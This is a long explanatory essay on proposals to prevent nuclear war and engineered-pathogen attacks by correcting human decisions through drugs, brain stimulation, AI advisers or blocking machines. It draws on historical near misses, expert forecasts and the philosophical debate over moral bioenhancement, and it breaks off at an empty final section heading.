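# Could technology prevent nuclear war and other mass killing by correcting human decisions, and could the correction become permanent?

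## What has been proposed, and where did the idea come from?

Nuclear war would begin with a human decision, and in each of the largest nuclear powers very few people can make it. For more than fifty years, psychologists, philosophers and, more recently, people who work on artificial intelligence have suggested ways to intervene in that decision, including a drug that makes leaders less aggressive, electrical stimulation of the brain, a computer that advises leaders, and a machine that blocks the worst choices. Each of these would be a correction, meaning a technical intervention intended to stop a person from making a catastrophic decision. Corrections are meant to reduce mass-casualty risk, the chance of an event that kills very many people. The discussion began with nuclear war and later expanded to include the release of an engineered pathogen.

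The first such proposal to attract worldwide attention came from the psychologist Kenneth Clark in September 1971. Clark's research on the effects of segregation had contributed to the US Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, and he was finishing a term as president of the American Psychological Association. Almost everybody expected his presidential address, "The Pathos of Power", to be about race. He said in an oral history, published as Columbia University Libraries' *Kenneth Clark* (2006), that he had decided against that because he saw race as one manifestation of a much deeper set of human problems.

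Clark argued that people had always worked out their relations by trial and error, and that the species could survive the errors while the worst weapons were clubs, arrows or even gunpowder. With nuclear weapons, a single irrational act could kill millions, and he thought religion, moral philosophy, law and education changed people too slowly to prevent it. Researchers had begun to show that drugs and direct brain stimulation affect emotion and motivation, and Clark thought science might be close to an intervention that would make kindness and empathy dominant over cruelty. He thought the people with the power to start a nuclear war needed it first. Leaders, and anyone who aspired to lead, should have to "accept and use the earliest perfected form of psychotechnological, biochemical intervention", in a sentence that the Columbia University Libraries interviewer read back to him. Clark foresaw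 the objection that this would take away a natural right to make mistakes, and answered that insisting on such a right in a world with nuclear weapons was itself immoral.

The wars of the time partly influenced the tone. Clark recalled during the Reagan years, again for Columbia University Libraries, that the bombing of Cambodia and talk of using limited nuclear weapons in Asia had horrified him, and that he carried around Einstein's warning that the split atom had changed everything except our way of thinking. Psychotechnology, as Clark called it, was meant to change that way of thinking and counter any single leader's ability to drag everyone else into catastrophe.

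Two people who read the text beforehand, a collaborator and his editor, told Clark he would "get clobbered" and tried to make him soften it, according to the Columbia University Libraries interviews. The New York Times ran the headline "Kenneth Clark Asks New Drugs to Curb Hostility of Leaders", and Clark estimated that 90 percent of the press clippings were hostile. In the interviews, he said the clergy were the angriest, followed by his colleagues in social psychology, who saw him as something of a traitor, and clinicians, who wanted any control of behavior to go through psychotherapy. Vice President Spiro Agnew named him and the psychologist B. F. Skinner as the two most dangerous men in America. Biochemists were friendlier, and some prison inmates wrote to volunteer for the research. This account is Clark's own recollection, so his ranking of his critics may not be exact. The geneticist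 Lederberg (1971), who had seen only press reports, wrote to congratulate Clark on "a wonderful metaphor" and scolded his colleagues for taking it literally, although Clark had meant it literally.

*A Pill for Peace?*, in Time, objected that the leaders who most needed a voluntary drug would refuse it, and that a compulsory drug would give power to whoever dispensed it. These objections have held up better than the abuse. Time also carried a reply from Karl Pribram, a Stanford psychologist, who said that it is generally rational people who fight wars, and seldom the enraged or the insane. This is a strong argument against a pill that merely calms people, but a weaker one against the gain in empathy and compassion that Clark usually described, because a perfectly rational leader may still lack those.

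### "Peace pill"

Clark spent years objecting to these two words. In an interview with the Dutch journalist Oltmans (1974), in *On Growth*, he says that the press invented the label, that he had called for research into controlling destructive impulses and strengthening good ones, and that he had done no experiments himself. His complaint is about half fair. No such drug existed, and the headlines omitted that his proposal depended on someone developing one. But his address did call for requiring leaders to take the treatment once it was perfected, and when the oral-history interviewer quoted that sentence to him as the gist of the proposal, Clark replied, "This is close".

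Clark conceded little on the substance. He told Oltmans that the powerful should be treated first, rather than criminals or people of low status, because only the powerful were an immediate danger to mankind. He thought voters and parties were choosing leaders for aggressiveness, tough-mindedness and an insensitivity that passed for realism, all of which he considered maladaptive after 1945. He did accept one criticism, that it would be "devastating" for a single major power to acquire the new outlook while its rivals kept the old one, and he wanted the United Nations to run the research openly so that no country could dominate it. He published the address's argument again in the epilogue of his 1974 book *The Pathos of Power*. The *Kirkus Reviews* reviewer agreed with most of the book but thought Clark's picture of man as half cruel and half loving was a dangerous oversimplification.

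By 1976 Clark was preparing another speech to the same association and promising Columbia University Libraries that he would "not retreat one inch". In the 1980s he told them that the idea was impractical because the decision-makers themselves would have to adopt it, and they did not share his view that they were playing "Russian and American roulette". He was essentially conceding Time's first objection, more than a decade after it was made. He did not say that he had been wrong about the danger or about the brain.

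### Delgado, Skinner and the retreat of the 1970s

Clark's confidence about the brain came largely from José Delgado, a Yale physiologist who implanted electrodes in animals and patients and became famous for halting a charging bull by radio. In *Science and Human Values*, a paper he gave in 1969, Delgado traced the nuclear "balance of terror" to a gap between fast material progress and slow mental progress, and hoped for a "psychocivilized society" that would close it. Clark said Delgado had shown "beyond question" that particular parts of the brain control particular emotions. Delgado's paper makes the more modest claim that electrical stimulation of specific areas can influence emotional and behavioral responses. That falls far short of lastingly increasing a president's compassion, and neither man had a method for doing so. Much of what Delgado recommended was an upbringing planned from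 infancy, neither authoritarian nor permissive, in which adults eventually explain to the child how they have shaped him.

Skinner, the third of the group, wanted to change people's environment rather than their brains. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, published the same year as Clark's address, Skinner (1971) described much of the struggle for freedom as escape from unpleasant treatment by other people, such as a slave driver's whip or a parent's nagging. He favored designing a better environment, in which people would behave well without such treatment. Clark admired Skinner but thought his method too slow. He told Columbia University Libraries that he chose biochemistry because "I don't think we have the time" for the errors that redesigning a society would involve.

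Within a few years these ideas had lost their respectability. Clark's drug for leaders had never been made, so the controversy was over existing programs, which dealt with people who had little power. Civil rights activists, civil libertarians, opponents of psychiatry and some members of Congress accused the National Institute of Mental Health, and surgeons who operated on the brain to curb violent behavior, of helping to suppress dissent. Casey (2015), in *The Surgical Elimination of Violence?*, records that several government inquiries rejected the accusation and gave the operations a qualified endorsement, while asking for better science and ethical safeguards. So the retreat did not follow from an official finding that such methods fail or that their users were political agents. On Casey's reading, no report could have settled the dispute, because one side was arguing about ultimate ends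 and the other about procedures.

In 1974, a Senate subcommittee published a 651-page study of federally supported behavior modification. The members wanted to know whether research subjects had enough protection and, according to the Office of Justice Programs (1974) abstract, whether the federal government should take part at all in programs that may alter "the substance of individual freedom". That same year, protests encouraged Delgado to return to Spain, as El-Hai recounts in *The Man Who Fought a Bull With Mind Control*. By the end of the decade, public outcry and court cases had ended many of the programs in American institutions. The Belmont Report had also set out principles for research on human subjects, and bioethics had become a field with its own specialists.

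The idea returned in 2008, when the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that science was giving people the power to do enormous harm faster than their moral motives were improving, and that biomedical ways of improving those motives deserved urgent research. Their proposal is called moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change to strengthen people's motivation to act morally. Thomas Douglas defended a more moderate version the same year. The philosophers seldom mentioned Clark, although whole paragraphs of his address could pass for theirs. But Clark wanted to treat a small number of people, while Persson and Savulescu were thinking of whole populations. The difference comes from who can now cause a catastrophe.

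### Who decides, and how quickly

Launch authority is the legal and practical power to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States it belongs to the president. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, quotes the official definition of nuclear command, which rests on the president's authority as chief executive and head of state. On paper, assessment, review and consultation come before an order. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), launch authority in China rests solely with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the general secretary of the Communist Party. Russia's published doctrine reserves the decision for the president. The defense minister and the chief of the general staff also carry briefcases that connect to the command system, and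 outside analysts disagree about whether the president needs the agreement of either to order a launch.

How long these people would have depends on how the crisis starts. If a war is already going badly or a threat builds up slowly, leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate, as Shanahan points out. They would have the least time under launch on warning, in which a state fires its missiles because its sensors indicate an incoming attack, before anything has landed. AI Frontiers gives the traditional window as roughly 15 to 30 minutes, but part of that goes to checking that the attack is real, so the leader has less time to decide. Hypersonic glide weapons, which maneuver around sensors and so come much closer before anyone detects them, could cut the whole window to under ten minutes.

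A state might accept such haste because of deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. Deterrence works only if the victim can still retaliate after being hit. States therefore value a second-strike capability, meaning weapons that would survive a first strike, especially those on submarines hidden at sea. A government can wait to see whether a warning was false if it trusts its submarines to survive, but it has a reason to fire early if it fears losing its weapons. Shanahan worries that AI systems able to track submarines and mobile launchers would spread that fear. A state can deter a rival that has more warheads. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, by the count in AI Frontiers, because the retaliation it could still deliver would outweigh any American gain.

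Deterrence also depends on the other side believing that the leader would order retaliation. A readiness to kill millions in response is the sort of disposition that Clark hoped to remove.

This picture fits engineered pathogens poorly. Building a nuclear arsenal takes a state, with reactors or enrichment plants, missiles and thousands of staff, so the list of people whose decision matters is short and mostly public. Someone who modifies a virus to spread or kill more effectively needs training, materials and a laboratory, much of which legitimate researchers already have. The dangerous decision-maker may therefore be anyone with the skill, and other people may learn the name only after the release, if at all. Threatening retaliation does little against an attacker whom nobody can identify or who expects to die. The decision may also take shape in private over months, with no alarm to alert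 anyone. Clark's plan of starting with the few most powerful people on Earth has no equivalent for pathogens. Either somebody must find the few dangerous individuals among the many skilled ones, or the correction has to reach everyone with the skill.

### Four kinds of correction

The proposals differ most in how hard they would make it for a person to go through with a catastrophic decision.

The mildest kind of correction informs the person making the decision. An early-warning system does this when it tells a president whether a radar track is a missile or a flock of birds, and Shanahan grants that AI might improve early warning, among other benefits. The president still makes the whole decision, including judging what the facts mean. In practice the president may exercise less judgment than that, because people under stress and time pressure tend to accept a machine's output over their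 own judgment or other evidence, which researchers call automation bias. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know AI had any part in producing the information they are given. That would make it harder for them to question it.

An AI adviser would go further and recommend a decision. Four minutes after an alert, for example, it might tell the president that the signals fit a sensor fault better than an attack, explain why, and recommend waiting for a second source. Because the adviser would have no power to act and the president could ignore it, it would be compatible with human control, the commitment that humans and not machines decide on the use of nuclear weapons, which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024. As of September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its formal nuclear decision-making. AI Frontiers doubts that political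 leaders would ever follow a machine against their own judgment. If that is right, an adviser would be least useful to overconfident leaders, who need one most. Clark expected little from computers. When Oltmans raised the global computer models then in fashion, Clark answered that a computer puts out only what somebody has put in.

Clark's drug is the standard example of the third kind, which alters a person's dispositions. After treatment the leader has the same legal powers and options, and possibly the same information, but wants different things. The leader still makes the final decision, but as a somewhat different person. Such a correction has to come well before the crisis, because a quarter of an hour is too short to change anyone's character. It would also affect more than nuclear orders, since a president with more empathy would make different decisions about negotiations, appointments,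 pardons and conventional war. Those changes might not all be welcome.

The last kind of correction blocks the decision itself. Savulescu and Persson imagined the purest version in 2012 and called it the God Machine. This computer would monitor every mind and intervene only when someone was about to carry out a gravely immoral decision, such as a mass killing, by changing that person's intention. It is a thought experiment, and no existing device comes near it. Blocking leaves people free to make every other choice, so in one respect it is gentler than the drug, which affects all of a leader's conduct to prevent a single act. But it gives the person no choice about the act it blocks. A more modest machine that monitored only the handful of people with launch authority might be enough to prevent nuclear war. To stop someone from making a pathogen, it would have to monitor everyone with the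 skill to make one, and no government has a list of them.

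## How much of the danger comes from bad decisions?

Technology that corrects human decisions could remove only the danger that depends on a decision it can change. A confused or reckless leader could start a nuclear war, but so could a leader who is thinking clearly, and a few routes to nuclear war involve no leader at all.

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, classify nuclear detonations as accidental, inadvertent or deliberate. In an accidental detonation, safeguards fail and a weapon explodes without any order from leaders. In an inadvertent one, a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires what it believes is a counterattack. In a deliberate one, a state attacks with accurate information. These categories suit a survey, but they are too coarse for judging ways to correct decisions. An attack by a drunk president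 who lashes out and an attack by a sober one who has weighed it for weeks both count as deliberate if the president has the facts right. The categories also leave out pathogens. It helps to separate six routes to mass killing instead.

### Six routes

The most familiar case is a false alarm, in which sensors or computers report an attack that is not happening. Better information would help most here, so an improved warning system or a good AI adviser could address much of this risk. A drug that made the president more compassionate might also help, but only by making the president less willing to retaliate at all, including against a real attack.

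A government can also misread what its sensors show, even when they work perfectly. It may think an exercise is cover for a first strike, or that a defensive mobilization is an offensive one. The London think tank Chatham House (2022) describes the risk of escalation as one of misunderstanding, misperception or miscalculation. An adviser could suggest innocent explanations, but often nobody outside the other government knows what it intends.

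A leader may also be impaired or impulsive because they are drunk, ill, exhausted or enraged. Clark's fear of a single irrational act was mostly about such leaders. Every kind of correction could in principle apply to them, but an adviser might do little for a president too drunk to take a phone call.

A calculated attack is harder to prevent by correcting decisions. The leader knows the facts and has decided that using nuclear weapons is better than the alternative, perhaps because a conventional war is going badly and defeat would end the regime. More information would help only if the calculation contained a mistake. Otherwise, prevention would require changing what the leader wants or having a machine block the order. Pribram's reply to Clark, that it is generally rational people who fight wars, applies to this kind of attack. Critics who think that global problems do not come from individual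 psychology at all would attribute most of the danger to calculated attacks.

Unauthorized launches and launches caused by technical faults don't depend on a leader's decision. If a submarine crew might fire without orders, a correction has to cover the crew. When a weapon malfunctions, the fault is in the engineering, not in anyone's judgment. Correcting Kennedy's judgment would have made no difference in January 1961, when, four days after he took office, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming sequence on the way down.

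More information would not help stop someone who means to release an engineered pathogen, and an AI adviser that explains pathogens well might help that person build one. Altering or blocking the person's decision would require finding them first.

History gives a rough idea of how often nuclear danger has come from leaders' decisions. A chapter by Bennett, published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, lists twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered using them or might have considered it. It also lists thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorized detonation, and finds no known close call involving a terrorist group or other non-state actor. The near-equal counts do not mean equal danger, because a bomb falling out of an aircraft and a president weighing a strike differ greatly in how likely they are to lead to a world war.

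### Near misses

On the night of September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had picked up nothing. He also said he had been only about half sure. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the flare of rockets.

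No one can know whether Petrov saved the world, because he had no launch authority and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. But he was right because he distrusted a machine, and training officers to defer to the machine's confidence rating would have pushed him toward the wrong conclusion. An AI adviser that relied only on the satellite data would have repeated the error with more authority, while one that also weighed the lack of radar confirmation and the oddness of a five-missile attack might have agreed with him.

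Six weeks later, NATO headquarters in Western Europe practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet commanders put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, saw reports of this and advised against raising the American alert in response. Historians still disagree about how seriously Moscow took the possibility of an attack. A secret review for the White House in 1990 concluded that the officers had made the right choice on instinct, without good information. This complicates the idea that better-informed people make safer decisions. If Perroots had known how worried some Soviet commanders were, he might have recommended matching their alert, and they would have seen NATO forces preparing for war.

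The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 combined several of the routes. Many of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites and then invade, and none of them knew that Soviet troops in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons. Kennedy leaned toward an air strike on the first day, but he had most of a week to deliberate in secret, and by the end he favored a blockade.

Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had sent four submarines toward Cuba whose captains could launch a nuclear attack without asking central command, according to *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016). On October 27, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force one of them, B-59, to the surface. The best-known account comes from an officer on board. In it, the exhausted captain had lost contact with Moscow, thought war might have begun, and ordered the crew to ready the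 nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, happened to be on that boat and talked him out of it. Other witnesses remember the episode less dramatically. Whichever account is right, correcting only Kennedy's and Khrushchev's decisions would have missed the person closest to firing a nuclear weapon.

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) collects thirteen such cases, which a shorter article of the same title (Aghlani, 2015) dates between 1962 and 2002. According to the Taipei Times (2014), Lewis and colleagues concluded that individuals had several times "saved the day", often by disobeying protocol or political guidance. This evidence is biased because a list of near misses includes only cases that ended well, so it can't be used to estimate how often human judgment would fail. But some of these cases ended well only because one person disagreed,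 which is a reason to be careful with corrections that make people more obedient or more uniform.

### Leaders who were ill, drunk or medicated

Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, secretly agreed with France and Israel in 1956 to attack Egypt and seize the Suez Canal. The operation failed within days and ended his career. Eden had suffered from recurrent infections since a surgeon accidentally cut his bile duct in 1953, and historians had long wondered about his medication. *Eden 'was on purple hearts during Suez crisis'* (Morris, 2006) reported that David Owen, a former foreign secretary who is also a doctor, had found a document by Eden's physician in the family papers. The physician had prescribed drinamyl, a mixture of an amphetamine and a barbiturate. Malcolm Lader, a clinical pharmacologist, told Morris that people on drinamyl become disinhibited, and that larger doses can bring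 on paranoia. Owen claimed that Eden would never have contemplated the operation if he had been well.

Owen's claim is hard to accept as it stands. The leaders of France and Israel planned the same war, and nobody has suggested they took drinamyl. A writer in The Spectator (1958) called it ridiculous to blame Eden's illness for a venture for which his colleagues were collectively responsible. A later thesis, *Cabinet Government and the 1956 Suez Crisis*, concludes that cabinet government still functioned and that the governing party's members of Parliament would have backed the policy however ministers had reached it. The drug may have made Eden more reckless and more secretive, but a healthy Eden might have done much the same. His case is also a warning about drugs for leaders, because the medicine a doctor gave him to help him function may have made his judgment worse.

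Richard Nixon's case bears more directly on nuclear weapons. On October 11, 1973, during the war between Israel and its neighbors, Nixon confused Syria with Egypt in a phone call with Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state and national security adviser, according to Haaretz's *When a Loaded Nixon Confused Syria and Egypt During Yom Kippur War* (2019). Half an hour later, the British prime minister wanted to speak to Nixon, and Kissinger asked his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, whether they could refuse: "When I talked to the president he was loaded." Scowcroft suggested saying that Nixon was not available, as CBS News reported from the transcripts, and Kissinger put the British off until morning. The vice presidency was vacant because Spiro Agnew had resigned the day before.

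In that case, two officials made a correction of sorts by telephone. But people who work around an impaired leader are not necessarily cautious themselves. On the night of October 24, Kissinger and a few other officials went further without Nixon. They answered a Soviet threat to send troops to the region by raising the alert level of American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, while the president was, by most accounts, asleep upstairs.

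A better-known story about Nixon has much weaker support. A paper from the University of Maryland repeats the report that in 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Joint Chiefs of Staff to check any emergency order from the president with him or Kissinger, although he had no legal authority to intervene. According to Time, the historian Stanley Kutler noted that no documents corroborate the story, and Schlesinger himself claimed he was careful not to interfere with the lawful chain of command. The History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* flatly rejects the story. The safest reading is that people around Nixon worried about a launch order, but nobody knows what would have happened if he had given one.

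Illness is fairly common among national leaders. *Stricken Before Election*, a medical history, lists at least six American presidents who had severe health crises before a national election between 1880 and 2020. Smith, Bhugra and colleagues (2025) write in *Mental incapacity in high office* that Ronald Reagan and the Finnish president Urho Kekkonen are both thought to have had dementia in office. But illness does not reliably lead to bad decisions. Kennedy took many drugs throughout the Cuban missile crisis, including steroids for Addison's disease, and recordings of his meetings show that he was lucid and more cautious than most of his advisers.

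Errors that healthy leaders make may matter more. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) cites simulated war games in which overconfident players were more likely to attack because they expected to win. McDermott thinks the problem is worst in personalist regimes, where one leader faces few institutional limits and picks advisers for loyalty, so he seldom hears that he is wrong. McDermott also doubts that the threat of retaliation would deter a narcissist with a painful terminal illness. No leader is known to have launched nuclear weapons for such a reason, so the size of this risk is a matter of judgment.

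### What forecasters expect

Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public gave 10 percent. Estimates varied even more within the groups than between them, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent.

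Williams and colleagues also asked experts and superforecasters how they would revise their forecasts if they learned that a particular type of detonation would happen by 2030. An accidental detonation would not change the median forecast in either group, and some participants thought it would reduce the danger by frightening governments into action. An inadvertent detonation would triple the forecast in both groups. A deliberate one would multiply it by 4 for experts and by 6.7 for superforecasters.

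Multiplying these multipliers by each group's estimates of how likely the detonations are gives a rough idea of which route matters more. The median expert gave a deliberate detonation by 2030 a 1 percent chance and an inadvertent one 1.3 percent. Multiplying these by 4 and 3 respectively makes the two routes about equally important. Superforecasters gave 0.5 percent and 0.1 percent, which makes the deliberate route more than ten times as important. The comparison is rough because medians do not strictly multiply, and it ignores everything after 2030. Better information could address about half of the danger from these two routes if the experts are right, but less than a tenth if the superforecasters are right.

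Newer work does not settle the disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports extraordinary uncertainty and attributes it mainly to disagreement about escalation, including which pathways are most likely and, to a lesser extent, whether anyone could control a war after the first nuclear use. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036*, published in February 2026, found that 78 percent of the experts it surveyed expected no nuclear use in the next ten years, up from 52 percent a year earlier. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities of nuclear use, and a single weapon would count as use. The change is still large for one year, and the share expecting Russia to use a nuclear weapon fell from 26 to 15 percent. Benton's *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Lancet commission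 of 37 specialists put nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, including to make bioweapons, at the top of a list of 17 threats to health up to 2100.

None of these forecasts has much of a track record. In a 2005 survey of 79 security specialists that Williams and colleagues describe, the median participant put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20 percent. None came, but that was the most likely outcome even if the estimate was exactly right. People also find it hard to keep such estimates consistent. McDermott recounts an experiment by Scott Plous in which people judged a nuclear war following a clash between NATO and the Soviet Union to be more likely than a nuclear war from any cause, which is impossible. Williams and colleagues had to discard at least one incoherent forecast from 50 of their 151 participants.

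### A simple model

A formula makes it easier to see what a correction would have to achieve:

*proportional reduction in risk = (share of risk that is correctable × share of decision-makers covered × effectiveness) − risk added*

Effectiveness is the fraction of the correctable risk that the correction removes for the people it covers. The added risk includes any new danger the correction creates, and is measured as a fraction of the original total risk.

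Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the risk is correctable, that the correction covers half of the relevant decision-makers, and that it works 40 percent of the time. The risk would then fall by 10 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10), which would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2045 from the median expert's estimate of 5 percent to 4.5 percent. If the correction also created new risk equal to 5 percent of the original, half of the gain would be lost and the chance would be 4.75 percent.

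Because the first three numbers are multiplied together, a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for another. A perfect drug that only one president takes does little to reduce the danger from other nuclear states. The added risk is then subtracted in full. For a correction that works by informing people, the superforecasters' answers suggest a correctable share nearer 0.1 than 0.5. At 0.1, with the other invented inputs unchanged, the benefit falls to 2 percent, and an added risk of 5 percent makes the world more dangerous than before.

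The formula also overstates the benefit of corrections in one respect, because it treats all decision-makers as equally dangerous. Time's objection to Clark's drug, that the leaders who most need it would refuse it, applies here too, and McDermott expects autocrats to refuse training against overconfidence. If the half who accept account for only a fifth of the correctable risk, the reduction in risk is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4 percent, which is less than the 5 percent of added risk.

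The near misses suggest that a correction might add risk by removing the dissenter. Automation bias is another possible source of risk. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. Nobody has measured any of these effects on a real nuclear decision, so 5 percent could easily be too high or too low.

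### Measures that change nobody's mind

Some measures would make a catastrophic decision less likely without changing anyone's motives or having machines advise them. Williams and colleagues asked about six general measures of this kind. The table gives the median estimates of how much each would reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe and how likely governments would be to adopt it within a few years.

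| Measure | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews, in which each state looks for ways its own systems could cause an unintended launch | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Assessment of AI risks | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
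| Ratifying the treaty that bans nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| Ending the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Treaty against producing material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not given | not given |

These estimates are opinions, and people who spend their careers on arms control may overrate it, but they set a useful standard. Experts expect a crisis network to reduce the risk by 25 percent. A correction that reached half of the risk and half of the decision-makers would match that only if it worked every time and added no danger. The main weakness of the conventional measures is that governments probably will not adopt them. The median expert saw only a 25 percent chance of getting the crisis network established, even with $500 million to spend on the effort.

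Hotlines matter because they address uncertainty about the other side's intentions, the problem that an adviser handles worst. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev's messages took hours to arrive, and their governments set up the first hotline the following year. The State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* lists a hotline message from Nixon to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev within days of the October alert. Skeptics in the survey pointed out that some states have not used their existing hotlines, that a government could use the line to mislead, and that talking does not remove the reasons for a conflict.

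Requiring a second official to agree to a launch is the most direct safeguard against an impaired president. No American missile officer can launch alone, and something similar may have saved B-59. The University of Maryland paper proposes that one or more officials should have to agree before the military carries out a presidential order. Experts thought this would help only modestly, and 8 percent of them and 11 percent of superforecasters thought it would make catastrophe more likely, because it might slow the response to an attack and make American deterrence less credible. A second official also protects mainly against one person's impaired judgment. Eden's colleagues went along with him over Suez, and a calculated decision may well have the support of the whole cabinet.

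The table gives no estimate for longer decision time, but much else depends on it. McDermott recommends that leaders ask why they might be wrong, consider other explanations and appoint someone to argue the opposite case, and admits that this takes time leaders in a crisis feel they lack. Leaders can also evade such checks. President Carter held the decisive meetings on the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state who opposed it, was out of town. A state that trusts its submarines to survive could gain time by giving up launch on warning. The median participant in Williams and colleagues' survey was less worried about submarines' survival than Shanahan, and would not have changed the forecast at all if submarines became easier to detect.

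The US military's Personnel Reliability Program screens people who handle nuclear weapons for problems such as heavy drinking, drug use and mental instability, and takes them off nuclear duty if it finds any. The president goes through no such check. In 1973 an Air Force major, Harold Hering, asked during missile training how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. Smith and colleagues found that many democracies have vague, untested or missing rules for a leader who becomes mentally incapable. They list compulsory psychiatric examinations and mandatory health disclosure among the proposed remedies, but consider it debatable whether these would be practical or wise. Since a medical examination can at best detect illness, it would miss a healthy person who has decided to attack.

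Screening suits laboratories better than most of these measures, because it can cover people a hotline or second signature would not reach. But it is far from reliable. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory with authorized access to the bacteria, sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins killed himself before any trial.

The most ambitious proposal is to keep dangerous people from gaining power. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history, and that advanced technology could let such people do much greater harm. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors*, one of their ideas is to develop better measures of these traits. Keeping such people out of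 power would help prevent some calculated attacks as well as impulsive ones, because it concerns what a leader wants.

A usable test would have to be very accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 10 of every 1,000 candidates for high office are malevolent and that a test classifies 90 percent of both groups correctly. It would catch 9 of the 10 but also flag 99 of the other 990, so about eleven in every twelve people it flagged would not be malevolent. Clever candidates would also have a strong incentive to practice for it. In a personalist regime, the official who administers the test works for the leader, who is the person who most needs to take it. 80,000 Hours still thinks that work on the problem could be among the best ways of improving the long-term future, but it knows of fewer promising openings there than in its main priorities.

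## Does the danger give us reason to alter people's moral motives?

Hotlines, second signatures and screening leave people's motives as they are. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu argue that this is no longer safe, developing an argument they first published in 2008. They claim that people can do great harm more easily than equal good, and that technology is putting the worst harm within reach of more and more people. In their view, human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools, so it copes badly with strangers and the distant future, and moral education has improved it too slowly. They add that moral dispositions have a biological basis, and that strengthening them biomedically does not differ in kind from teaching. They conclude that scientists should urgently look for a moral bioenhancement that works.

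They most want to prevent ultimate harm, their term for making worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. It is so bad mainly because it would prevent everything good that might have come later, so they give great weight to even a very small chance of it. They write that a superpower could already cause it by exterminating all sentient life with nuclear weapons. That is almost certainly an exaggeration. A full-scale nuclear war could kill billions of people, many of them through famine, and still leave survivors among humans and other animals. Their example of a terrorist planting radioactive bombs in twenty huge cities falls even further short of ultimate harm. But if their argument works at all, it works for any event that kills millions, so it doesn't depend on a threat to all life.

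### Harming and helping

Much of the debate has been about whether harming is easier than helping. The 2008 paper cited the student who shot and killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, and said that hardly anyone ever gets the chance to save 32 people as quickly. The British philosopher John Harris, the argument's most persistent critic, called this claim "manifestly absurd" in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He cites Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Harris adds that voting money for vaccines also takes minutes, and that eradicating smallpox probably saved at least as many people as the disease had been threatening.

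Persson and Savulescu reply that Schuringa could save those passengers only because someone else was about to kill them. Such chances are rare, while anyone who drives through a city could kill several people on any day. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign in every country, but a group could start a pandemic much faster by releasing the virus in the major airports. They also raise a harder objection to their view, that people in rich countries could each save more than a thousand lives by giving to the best charities. They answer that donors have this opportunity because of global inequality and the people who built the charities. They also compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards to stay up but falls if one is removed. For the same reason, someone who shoots the operator of a doomsday machine saves the world only until the next operator comes along.

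The two philosophers have the stronger argument here, but they show only that people have many opportunities to do harm. The danger also depends on how many people want to take those opportunities, and hardly any drivers who pass a crowd swerve into it. The two philosophers also point out that pilots, doctors and chefs have power over hundreds of lives, and that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing it. This supports better institutions at least as much as better motives. Their example of Ebola as a virus with no practical vaccine is also out of date, because regulators approved one in 2019. Someone might still design a new pathogen faster than others could design a defense, but Harris was right that defenses sometimes catch up.

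### A morality for small groups

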